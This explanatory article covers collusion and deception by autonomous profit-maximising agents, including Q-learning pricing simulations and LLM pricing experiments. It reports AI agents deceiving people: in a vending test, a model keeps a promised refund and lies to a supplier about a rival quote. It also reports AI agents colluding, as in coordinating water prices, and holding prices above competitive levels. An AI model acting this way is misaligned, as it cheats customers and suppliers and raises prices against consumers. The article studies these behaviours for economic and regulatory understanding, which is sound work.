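# Collusion and deception by autonomous profit-maximising agents in markets

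## What do collusion and deception mean when a program trades?

In a market, an autonomous agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions, such as setting a price, placing an order or messaging a supplier, without a person approving each one. Firms use such programs to price goods, buy stock and trade securities, usually with profit as the only goal. Economists have asked for more than a decade whether these programs can keep prices high together without being told to. Most current work builds on simulations from 2020, in which Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against one another. Since language models began to run simulated businesses, researchers have also asked whether the agents mislead customers, suppliers and rivals.

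Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, both colluded and deceived in tests. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, had the model run a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. BusinessDay reports that the model was told to do whatever it takes to maximise the bank balance. When a customer asked for a refund on an expired Snickers bar, the model agreed but then kept the money because "every dollar matters", according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In a variant where several machines competed at one location, the model coordinated with a rival on the price of bottled water, which rose to 3 dollars, according to Futurism.

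"Collusion" and "deception" need exact definitions when they are used to assess evidence, though their everyday meanings are good enough for describing these episodes informally. For collusion, an exact definition requires knowing what competition alone would have produced.

### Competition in prices and in quantities

Economists have two standard models of competition among a few firms. In Bertrand competition, firms set prices and customers decide how much to buy from each. If two sellers offer identical goods and have identical costs, either can take the whole market by charging a cent less, so the price falls until it equals cost. Most real goods differ a little, for instance in brand or location, so a seller who charges slightly more than its rival still keeps some customers. Undercutting therefore stops at a price somewhat above cost.

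In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities, and the price settles at the level where buyers will buy the total. Suppose two firms can produce for free and the price is 12 minus the total quantity. If each sells 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16, and neither can do better by changing its own quantity alone. If both cut output to 3 units, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18. But a firm whose rival sells 3 does best by selling 4.5, which earns it 20.25 and leaves the rival with 13.5.

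A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no firm gains by changing only its own action. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium price of a game played once. The monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit, and is the price a single owner of all the firms would set. Any price above the competitive price is supracompetitive, whatever its cause.

Securities trading can have the Cournot structure. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) studies a market in which two traders privately know what an asset is worth and decide how much of it to order, while larger orders move the price against them. In the competitive equilibrium, each orders 0.71 units per unit of the asset's value. A cartel, meaning competitors who restrain competition to share what a monopolist would earn, would trade less. Each member would order 0.53 units per unit of value and make 9/8 of the competitive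 profit. The proportions are the same as in the toy example, where the cartel quantity is 3 units instead of 4 and the profit is 18 instead of 16.

### Four firms and a tempting cut

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses a Bertrand market with four firms that is small enough to work through by hand. Each firm sells one product, and the share of customers who buy from firm *i* is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{(a-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

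Here *p* is a price, *a* is the quality of the product (2 for every firm) and *a*₀ is the value of buying nothing (0). The smaller the parameter μ, set here at 0.25, the more customers switch for a small saving. Each unit costs 1 to make, so a firm's profit per period is (*p* − 1) × *q*.

The competitive price in this market is 1.331. At that price, each firm sells to 24.6 per cent of customers and earns 0.0815. At the monopoly price of 2.054, each firm sells to 19.1 per cent and nearly a quarter of customers buy nothing, but profit per firm rises to 0.2011.

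If three firms hold their price at 2.05 while the fourth cuts to 1.50, the fourth firm's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08, according to Lee. A slightly smaller cut is more profitable, and Lee's formula is enough to find it. In the denominator, the three rivals contribute 3 × 0.806 and the option of buying nothing contributes 1, for a total of 3.417. The firm's profit is highest where the extra margin from a higher price just offsets the loss of customers, which for this demand curve is where *p* − 1 = μ/(1 − *q*). Solving the two equations together gives a price of about 1.60, a share of 58.7 per cent and a profit of about 0.355, with about 0.10 for each rival.

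In a game played once, every firm would therefore cut, and the high price could not last. Repetition changes the calculation. Suppose all four hold 2.05 as long as everyone else does, and after any cut they charge 1.33 for good. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to the next period's profit relative to this period's. Holding the price is worth 0.2011 in every period, which sums to 0.2011/(1 − δ). Cutting brings 0.355 once and 0.0815 ever after, or 0.355 + 0.0815 × δ/(1 − δ). Holding pays at least as much when

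$$\delta \ge \frac{0.355-0.2011}{0.355-0.0815} = \frac{0.154}{0.274} \approx 0.56$$

With a discount factor of 0.95, a firm's discounted profits are 4.02 if it holds its price and 1.90 if it cuts, so it holds. With a discount factor of 0.5, they are 0.40 and 0.44, so it cuts. The threshold also depends on how long the punishment lasts. One period at the competitive price costs the firm 0.12, less than the 0.154 it gained by cutting, so a one-period price war wouldn't deter even a very patient firm. Two periods are enough if the discount factor is at least 0.74. The number of firms also affects the threshold. The same calculation for two firms gives about 0.39, which fits the old view in economics that larger groups find collusion harder.

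The threat must also be credible. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) requires that carrying out the punishment be optimal, given the scheme. That condition holds here because once the others charge 1.33, a firm can do no better than charge 1.33 too. Harsher price wars, with prices below the competitive level, also reduce the punisher's own profit. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) distinguishes such costly punishment from costless punishment, which it notes deters less, especially when firms are not very farsighted.

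The equivalent of patience depends on the type of program. Most pricing studies use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward. A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimated future profit for each price it could charge in each situation, and its designer sets the discount factor as a number. An LLM agent, which uses a large language model to make decisions from instructions and the market's history, may have no such number. In Lee's prompt, the goal is the highest cumulative profit "over the long run" in a game of unknown length, which implies patience but doesn't specify how much.

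Researchers summarise where a market ends up with a collusion index. In Lee's version, which measures profit, it is

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

where π̄ is average profit per firm, π^N is profit at the competitive price and π^M is profit at the monopoly price. The index is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. Others put price in the formula, or, as Tran and Yu do for securities, the volume of trading. The choice matters, as the last row here makes plain (all values follow from Lee's formula).

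| Situation | Price | Profit per firm | Price index | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the competitive price | 1.33 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| All at the monopoly price | 2.05 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| One firm makes the best cut | 1.60; rivals 2.05 | 0.355; rivals 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| All at 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.03 | 2.31 | −0.40 |

Four firms that charge 3.00 will price most of their customers out of the market, so on the profit index alone they would look more competitive than firms that actually compete.

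### High prices that are not collusion

Collusion is restraint of competition that lasts because rivals would punish a firm that deviated. A firm deviates when it abandons the shared high price, or restrained trading, to take a larger share. Enforcement is a response by rivals that makes the deviation unprofitable. Collusion is explicit when it relies on messages or an agreement, like the one over bottled water, and tacit when the firms never communicate.

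This definition follows the economist Joseph Harrington, for whom colluding firms use strategies that reward staying at the high price and punish leaving it. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses the term more broadly, applying "algorithmic collusion" to any supracompetitive outcome. It reports the argument of Ibrahim Abada and colleagues that high prices harm consumers whatever strategy produces them. That argument is right about harm but is a poor guide to remedies, because a measure that breaks up a punishment scheme will do nothing where no scheme exists.

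Parallel pricing is the easiest case to distinguish from collusion. If the cost of making each unit in Lee's market rises from 1.00 to 1.10, the competitive price rises from 1.33 to 1.43, and all four firms raise their prices by the same amount at about the same time. Each firm is responding to its own costs, without restraining competition.

Price-following is harder to classify because it can look like retaliation from the outside. When one firm cuts its price, its rivals lose customers, and a rival that cares only about this period's profit will usually lower its own price by part of the cut. In the two-firm market that Tran and Yu audit, such a rival follows by 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut. If both firms charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that lowers its price by five to eight cents is only maximising its current profit. A rival that drops all the way to 1.63 is cutting more than current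 profit requires. Tran and Yu count this as enforcement if it makes the first firm's cut unprofitable, even when the rival is just following a rule to copy the last price.

Following a rival's prices without communicating is also generally lawful. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that liability for collusion requires an agreement, so it largely excludes tacit coordination, and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) says American courts read the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, in much the same way. The economic and legal definitions of collusion therefore differ. Programs that punish every price cut but never communicate may collude in the economist's sense without breaking the law. Two firms that agree on a price may break the law without colluding in that sense, if neither would punish the other for cheating.

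Some high prices are simply mistakes. In four of Lee's 20 runs with four copies of Google's Gemini model, prices stayed at 3.00, where the agents happened to set them in the first period. By the formula, a firm that cut alone to about 1.79 would have earned 0.54 in that period, roughly sixteen times the 0.034 it was making. Even if the others had responded by charging the competitive price permanently, it would have earned 0.0815 a period afterwards, still more than double what it made at 3.00, so the threat of a return to competition gave no firm a reason to keep its price there. The agents nevertheless described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave.

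Mistakes can also overshoot by less, which makes them harder to spot. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, Cho and Williams (2024) model two firms that consider only the current period, so threats about the future cannot influence them. Prices still repeatedly climb to collusive levels as the firms update their pricing programs. A price above the competitive level is therefore a reason to check whether firms are enforcing collusion, but it does not prove that they are.

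### Deception, error and intent

Deception is causing another party to hold a false belief in order to gain from it. The simplest way is to make a false statement. Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, told a supplier in the vending simulation that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower", which Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* classes as a lie and a negotiation tactic. A trader can also mislead others by placing a large buy order and planning to cancel it before it executes, which shows them demand that does not exist.

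An omission is deceptive when it leaves uncorrected a false belief that the agent helped to create and profits from. For example, the model gained by letting the customer go on expecting the promised refund for the Snickers bar. This was deceptive even if the promise was sincere when the model made it, and even though later changing one's mind is not lying. A shop that does not volunteer its wholesale cost is not deceiving the customer, because it has created no false belief about that cost, although the law may require disclosure in particular trades.

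An error isn't linked to gain. An agent that promises delivery on Tuesday because its stock record is out of date misinforms the buyer, but it would have sent the same message if the mistake had cost it money. Bluffing is closer to a borderline case. "I can't go above two dollars" is a conventional opening in a negotiation, and an experienced counterpart discounts it, so perhaps nobody ends up believing anything false. A false claim about another supplier's quote is harder to excuse in this way, because it concerns a fact outside the negotiation and works only if the supplier who hears it believes it.

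"In order to gain" sounds like a claim about a mind, which raises the question of what could make it true of a program. A Q-learner threatens its rivals only in the sense that its table selects low prices after a rival's cut, which a researcher can check by forcing a cut and watching the response. LLM agents also write out plans and reasons, but these don't always match the market or what the agents do. The agents stuck at 3.00 wrote fluently about an equilibrium that did not exist, and Tran and Yu found that most agents that wrote of price wars never waged one. Both papers cite earlier work showing that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its action. Lee therefore treats the agents' notes as description, and Tran and Yu recommend treating them as hypotheses to test.

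If an agent makes false claims when they are profitable, and stops when they no longer are or when the truth would be equally profitable, then the false claims depend on the gain, and it is reasonable to say that the agent makes them "in order to" profit. This describes a pattern of behaviour and requires no view on whether the program has beliefs or wishes. Establishing the pattern takes more than one transcript, because a single false quote to a supplier could be a lie or a confabulation.

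### What "unbounded" adds to "profit-maximising"

Economics textbooks already assume that firms maximise profit, so an unbounded profit objective needs some explaining. In one sense, it is unbounded because no amount of profit counts as enough. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a description of the vending test, gives the score as the money balance at the end of the year, where higher is better. An agent with 8,000 dollars therefore has the same reason to pursue the next dollar as it had at 500. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a trial with a real shop in the company's San Francisco office, the model was instructed to "generate profits" and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. These terms set a minimum balance but no level of profit at which to stop. The market can still limit profit even when the goal does not. Lee's four firms, for example, cannot earn more than about 0.80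 a period between them. Limiting the goal would not obviously help, since a firm content with 0.20 a period would have no reason to make the profitable price cut that competition depends on.

The objective also sets no limit on means. "Whatever it takes" makes this explicit, but an instruction that only names the goal sets no limit either. The model's training may supply one. Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely dropped the deceptive negotiating tactics of earlier models and that Fable 5 brought them back, so conduct depends on more than the wording of the goal.

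Finally, the objective gives no weight to anyone else's losses. In Lee's market, the profit formula contains only the firm's own price, cost and sales. When all four firms move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, their combined profit rises by 0.48 a period. The standard measure of customers' benefit for this demand curve, which Lee also uses, falls by 0.66, so firms and customers together lose about 0.18.

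## How do learning algorithms come to keep prices high without communicating?

A Q-learning program can start with no information about demand, costs or rivals. It tries different prices, records the profit from each and gradually shifts towards the most profitable ones. Prices often end up high even though the program has no instruction to cooperate.

### The table and how it changes

A Q-learner's table has a row for every situation the program distinguishes and a column for every price it may charge. In a simple market with two sellers, the situation is the pair of prices they charged in the last period. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total discounted profit the seller will make if it charges price *a* in situation *s* and the prices with the highest estimates after that.

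After each period, the program corrects the single cell it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here π is the profit just earned, *s*′ is the new situation, δ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The bracket adds that profit to the discounted value of the best price in the next row. If α is 0.15, the old estimate moves 15 per cent of the way towards this sum. The second term in the bracket matters most for collusion. A price cut may earn a lot today, but its estimate will fall if it leads to a row where every price earns little.

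A program that always charged the price with the highest estimate would learn little about other prices. Q-learners therefore explore by charging a random price with probability ε. Designers usually let ε decay, for example as ε = e^(−βt), where *t* counts periods. If β is 0.000004, the program still picks at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, but less than one time in fifty after a million.

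With enough exploration, this procedure provably finds the best policy for a single learner in an environment that doesn't change. The proof doesn't apply to two learners, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. Economists therefore run simulations and inspect the tables afterwards.

### How a price war gets into the table

An invented market with two sellers shows how an algorithm can learn to punish a rival's price cut. Each seller charges either a high or a low price. They earn 10 each if both charge the high price and 5 each if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 13 and its rival earns 1. The table has only two rows, one for when the sellers charged the same price last period and one for when their prices differed.

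Suppose that, with its current table, the rival charges the high price after a period in which prices matched and the low price after one in which they differed. Our seller has a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, and all four cells of its own table start at 90. Prices matched last period.

1. The seller tries the low price and earns 13. Prices now differ, and the best estimate in that row is 90, so the bracket is 13 + 0.9 × 90 = 94. The cell moves halfway there, to 92.
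2. The seller tries the high price while the rival charges the low one, and earns 1. The bracket is 82 and the cell falls to 86.
3. The seller tries the low price, as does the rival, and earns 5. Prices match again, and the best estimate in that row is now 92. The bracket is 87.8 and the cell falls to 88.9.
4. Both charge the high price and the seller earns 10. The bracket is 92.8 and the cell rises to 91.4.

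| Last period's prices | Price charged now | Start | After four periods | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | High | 90 | 91.4 | 100 |
| Same | Low | 90 | 92.0 | 98.5 |
| Different | High | 90 | 86.0 | 86.5 |
| Different | Low | 90 | 88.9 | 95 |

After four periods, the algorithm already chooses the low price when prices have differed, because staying high against a low-priced rival earned almost nothing. At a shared high price, its table still gives a higher estimate for cutting than for holding, but this reverses as those estimates are updated more times. A cut earns 3 extra immediately but loses 5 one period later, which is worth 4.5 today, so holding the high price ends up with the higher estimate.

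The seller's table now selects the same prices as the rival's, and neither program can increase its profit by changing its strategy alone. If one cuts its price, both charge the low price for one period and then return to the high one. The arrangement would break down if the discount factor were below 0.6.

However, always charging the low price is also stable if both sellers do it. Against a rival that does this, the low price is worth 50 and the high price 46 in both rows, so neither seller has a reason to change. The example explains why a price war can persist as a learned response, but not why learners would arrive at it rather than at plain competition.

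### Two sellers and fifteen prices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pairs of Q-learners set prices repeatedly until their behaviour settled. The market uses the same demand formula as Lee's but has two sellers instead of four. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Each Q-learner had a discount factor of 0.95 and chose from 15 equally spaced prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price.

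The experiment covered 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended once neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions met this condition, after 850,000 periods on average for settings in the middle of the range.

The settled programs scored between 0.70 and 0.90 on the profit index, and the combination studied most closely scored 0.85. Both sellers charged the same constant price in only 28 per cent of that combination's sessions. In the others, one seller always charged more than the other, or prices moved in short cycles. In about half of the sessions, each program charged the most profitable prices it could, given the other's table, and the average shortfall across all sessions was 0.2 per cent. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the programs had overlooked a much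 better price, as Lee's agents did at 3.00.

The index fell sharply when punishment was impossible or pointless. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish price cuts, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. With a discount factor of 0.35, which gives future profits little weight, the index was 0.16, and rounding the competitive price up to the nearest permitted price could account for up to 0.12 of that.

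The researchers then forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period and let both programs respond from their tables. When the shared price had been 1.78, the rival cut its own price to about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the first cut. Prices stayed above the competitive level even during the price war, and in most cases they returned to their original level within five to seven periods. In the setting the researchers examined closely, the cut that was most profitable in the short run reduced the seller's overall profit in more than 95 per cent of cases. From 1.78, a cut typically cost the seller 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit.

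After a small cut, both programs' prices went lower still before they recovered. A disturbed system that simply drifted back to its resting point wouldn't do this. The program that had made the cut also kept its price low once it was free to choose, although its rival had not yet retaliated. Its table already favoured a low price in that situation, as it would if earlier cuts had led to price wars.

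None of the programs learned to punish a price cut forever, which is the threat textbooks often use. Random exploration during training constantly produces accidental cuts, and programs that punished every cut forever would soon be stuck at low prices.

### Taking turns, and watching only the market price

Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had sellers set prices in turn, because two programs rarely change their prices at the same moment. Each seller reacted only to its rival's current price. The goods were identical, so the cheaper seller took the whole market. With seven possible prices and 500,000 periods of training, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in a collusive equilibrium, 241 of them at the monopoly price. When Klein forced one seller to cut its price in those 241 runs, prices fell for a few periods and then jumped back, and the seller that cut lost money overall.

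With 25 possible prices, this pattern largely disappeared. The programs undercut each other in small steps until one of them jumped back to a high price, and then the undercutting began again. The same seller always made this costly jump, and the other benefited. Average profits remained above the competitive benchmark, but almost none of these runs were equilibria, and little evidence remained that punishment kept profits high.

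*Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), by the same four economists as the 2020 study, tested sellers that cannot see what their rivals do. It used Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce. Each program saw only last period's market price, and demand was randomly strong or weak, so a low price could mean either that the rival had produced too much or that demand had been weak. The competitive output was 100 units per firm, and the cartel output was 75.

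The profit index still reached 0.76. Calzolari and colleagues separated the effect of hidden output from that of random demand and found that hiding output lowered the index by about 0.09. This effect roughly doubled when demand swings were larger.

A program that remembers only one price cannot count how long a price war has lasted, but the average learned response still brings price wars to an end. Each program produces more when the last price was lower, but the increase is small enough for the price to recover a little each period. Output falls as the price recovers, and the price war gradually ends. The programs also start price wars after weak demand, when nobody has cheated. This reduces profits, but if they ignored low prices in weak periods, a seller could overproduce and the low price would be attributed to weak demand.

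### What raises or lowers the index

Calvano and colleagues varied their market one feature at a time.

| Market | Profit index |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller with a unit cost of 0.25, the other with 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Smaller random swings in demand | 0.80 |
| Larger random swings in demand | 0.70 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
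| A seller that enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

The decline with more sellers is consistent with theory, but it is partly due to poorer training. A third seller expands the table from 3,375 cells to around 50,000, and a fourth to more than 750,000, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When three sellers explored more, the index rose to about 0.75. In the last row, punishments were mild and a sizeable share of price cuts were profitable, so the high prices there are weaker evidence of collusion than they appear from the index.

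How a program learns also affects prices. Q-learning updates only the estimated value of the price the seller charged. If both sellers in the two-firm market charge 1.80, each earns 0.327. By the demand formula, one of them would have earned 0.364 in that period by charging 1.61 instead, but its table doesn't reflect this until it happens to try 1.61 in the same situation. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2024) found that prices can fall sharply when programs also update the value of prices they did not charge.

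Q-learners may reach high prices through poor learning in one design and through punishment in another. The Asker result might suggest poor learning, but *Algorithmic collusion* argues that the programs in that analysis explore mechanically rather than at random. A program can explore this way if its estimates all start very high, because the estimate for each price then falls when the program tries it, and the program moves on to the next. With random exploration, it says, programs that update one price at a time do learn to punish.

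Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can generalise from one price to similar ones. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler found that programs of this kind generally settle closer to the competitive price than table-based Q-learners do, so the 2020 result may not hold for every learning program.

### High prices without threats

Sellers can also reach high prices when neither program has learned to punish. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) is a general introduction to the subject, and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* proves the theorems, which concern regret, the difference between what a program earned and what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. A program is a no-regret learner if its average regret shrinks towards zero over time, whatever its rival does.

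Suppose one firm deploys such a learner, and its rival then draws a price at random from a fixed range every period. The rival cannot threaten anyone, because nothing the learner does affects the rival's prices. The goods cost nothing to make, and a single buyer will pay at most 1 and chooses the cheaper seller. Ordinary competition would push the price close to 0.

If the rival draws its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a learner charging *p* makes the sale with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average. These earnings are highest at *p* = 0.5, so the learner settles there and earns an average of 0.25 a period. The rival makes the sale whenever it draws a price below 0.5, and earns an average of 0.125 a period. The buyer pays 0.375 on average.

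The rival can do better by choosing its distribution of prices more carefully. Suppose that in 37 per cent of periods (1/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718) it charges exactly 1. In the rest, it charges between 0.37 and 1, with the odds set so that, across all periods, the probability of a price above *p* is 1/(*ep*). The learner then earns about 0.37 at any price in this range, because a higher price loses just enough sales to cancel the gain. A slight adjustment to the odds makes a price just under 1 the learner's best choice. The rival undercuts that price 63 per cent of the time and also earns about 0.37. Together they earn 2/*e*, or about 74 per cent, of what a monopolist would. The paper's numerical results give the same figure as a lower limit on how high prices can go in this way.

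The rival has a reason not to undercut the learner all the time. If it always charged 0.45, the learner would drift to just below 0.45, and continued undercutting would push both prices towards zero. The learner's response to a lasting cut could be called a hidden threat. But a learner that ranks prices by their results over a long history would barely react to a single cut, so the forced-cut test that revealed price wars among Q-learners could detect nothing here.

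The result also depends on the two firms using different kinds of program. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* shows that prices converge to the competitive level when both firms use a common type of no-regret learner that ranks prices by their average past performance, at least in a market where the cheapest seller makes every sale.

### The objection from time

*Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective, and only if competitors commit to the same algorithm. For example, a firm that changed its price every hour would need 97 years to get through 850,000 periods. If it changed its price every minute, it would need about 19 months, and for much of that time it would be charging random prices to real customers. With a discount factor of 0.95, profit that arrives 100 periods from now counts for 0.6 per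 cent of its value, so the eventual gains from collusion are worth almost nothing at the start.

Calvano and colleagues answer that profits start to rise well before the programs settle. They also expect firms to train their programs in simulation first, as developers do with programs that play board games. A pricing program trained this way would still face an unfamiliar partner in the real market, so the researchers paired settled programs with new partners and switched exploration off. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. In the version with hidden output, it fell from 0.75 to 0.40 and rose back above 0.60 within a few thousand periods. Training in simulation therefore shortens the process considerably, but a few thousand periods is still several months if prices are set hourly, and the new partners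 had all trained under the same conditions.

Slow learning matters less in securities trading, where millions of interactions can fit into days or even hours. Faster learning methods could help in ordinary markets, but the findings on deep RL make it uncertain whether faster learners would collude as much. Klein considers it unlikely that any firm prices with Q-learning alone and presents his simulations as a proof of concept. The objection is therefore strong against table-based learners that start with no prior knowledge in a slow market, but much weaker against language models, which can set prices without first training in the market.

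## Do language models collude when told only to maximise profit?

A language model can price a product on its first day in a market because its training text already covers costs, demand and competition. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) introduced an experiment to test whether such models also keep prices high. Later researchers have adapted the experiment to other models and markets.

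### The standard experiment

Two sellers compete in the market that Calvano and colleagues used for Q-learners, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. A separate LLM agent sets each seller's price, and a run lasts 300 periods. In every period, each agent's model receives a new prompt containing its goal, its unit cost and a price above which no customer would buy. The prompt also lists both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profits over the last 100 periods. It includes two short files that the agent wrote in the previous period, one of plans and one of insights. The model writes down its observations, rewrites both files and chooses a price.

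The files matter because the model has no memory between calls. When Fish and colleagues tested a seller with no rival, all 12 runs with the files reached the monopoly price, but only 6 of 12 did without them.

Fish and colleagues instruct each agent to put the user's long-run profit above everything else. The instructions don't mention retaliation or price wars, and they don't reveal the demand formula or that the rival is a program. The agents cannot exchange messages, unlike the vending agents that agreed on the price of water.

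The main runs, from December 2023 and January 2024, used an early version of GPT-4 that is now obsolete. Of five models tested, only GPT-4 found the monopoly price when it had no rival. When two GPT-4 agents competed, they charged more than the competitive price, and under one wording of the instructions their profits came close to the monopoly level. They did this within 300 periods, whereas Q-learning agents took about 850,000 periods to settle.

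In February 2026, Fish and colleagues tested the same wording on GPT-5.2, set to a high level of reasoning. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72. The profit index averaged 0.43, with a median of 0.60. Like the older model, GPT-5.2 set high prices, but it earned less from them.

### What a few words change

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions with the same goal. One adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other allows risky or aggressive experiments and includes the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

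Across 21 runs with each wording, the profitability wording led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price. The undercutting wording led to an average price of 1.69 and a profit index of 0.55, still well above the competitive level. When the researchers asked agents with the profitability wording whether lower prices sell more, they said yes in all 20 trials, so a lack of this knowledge does not explain their higher prices.

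A third version changed the undercutting wording to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. Impatience should undermine collusion, but the average price barely changed. The agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to make it less important, led the model to consider it more.

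The wording of the instructions also affected profits in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If two bidders both value an item at 1, competition should push their bids up to about 1 and leave them almost no profit. Agents earned an average of 0.115 per auction when their instructions noted that lower bids mean lower payments, compared with 0.006 when the instructions noted that higher bids win more often.

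A merchant could therefore raise prices through an innocently worded prompt, and asking the model whether it would collude may give false reassurance. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it said no.

### Do the agents fear price wars?

Fish and colleagues examined the agents' written plans to find out why the profitability wording led to higher prices. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mention a price war, and 221 of these are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Agents given the profitability wording wrote about 60 per cent of those 221.

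The researchers then tested whether such sentences affect prices. They returned a completed run to an early period, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices were on average 0.039 higher than in the original runs. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices were 0.038 lower. Erasing the insights cannot explain both a rise and a fall, so the content of the plans influences prices. But the effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and fewer than 3 in 1,000 of the agents' sentences mentioned price wars.

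Even if the agents feared price wars, their rivals might not have started one. Fish and colleagues estimated how agents responded to ordinary price changes after the first 100 periods. If a rival's price was 10 cents lower in one period, an agent given the profitability wording charged about 1 cent less in the next. An agent given the undercutting wording charged about 0.2 cents less.

The researchers consider this pattern consistent with rewards and punishments. However, a seller that cares only about current profit would lower its price by 3 to 4 cents, according to Tran and Yu's range for a two-firm market. The agents' average response was weaker, so it is poor evidence of enforcement. Forcing one agent to make a large price cut would be a more direct test.

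### Four cheap models

Lee ran a similar experiment in the four-seller market described earlier, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The experiment used the cheapest models that Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI offered in September 2026, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. The agents received a shortened version of the profitability wording and a record of the last 20 periods. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 periods each time.

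When all four sellers used the same model, the results differed widely.

| Model used by all four sellers | Average final price | Profit index | Runs near monopoly profit | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | 5 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −0.15 | 4 of 20 | none |

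GPT-5 nano's index was negative because its sellers charged too much, not because they competed. In 14 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, more than even a monopolist would charge. The agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near rivals' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. This result is weak evidence about OpenAI's models in general, because GPT-5.2 reached high and profitable prices when it had more room to reason.

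The Claude and Gemini markets reached high prices largely because of the prices the agents started at and when they stopped changing them. Across all of Lee's markets, every Gemini agent opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude agent at exactly 2.50. Both prices are above the monopoly level, so the agents began by reducing them. After about 30 periods, they almost stopped changing their prices. From then on, Gemini agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude agents did so 18 per cent of the time. The agents therefore seldom carried out any threat of retaliation that may have kept prices high.

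Talk of price wars may accompany higher prices when the same model receives different instructions, but it is a poor guide to which models collude. DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53 per cent of their plans and insights, compared with 26 per cent for Gemini and 4 per cent for Claude, yet DeepSeek's own markets were much more competitive than those of the other two.

### Unequal patience and unequal information

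Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether prices stay high when sellers differ. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason, in the two-seller market. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods, and a run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods. They stated each agent's discount factor in its instructions.

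Two patient agents, with a discount factor of 0.95, settled at an average price of 1.80, 22 per cent above the competitive price. Two impatient agents, with a discount factor of zero, settled at the competitive price. When a patient agent faced an impatient one, the average price was 1.62, 10 per cent above the competitive price. When both were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices, the average was 1.58, 7 per cent above the competitive price.

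These results are compatible with the finding that a preference for earlier profit made no difference. An agent can prefer earlier profit and still have a discount factor of 0.95, whereas a factor of zero means ignoring future profit altogether.

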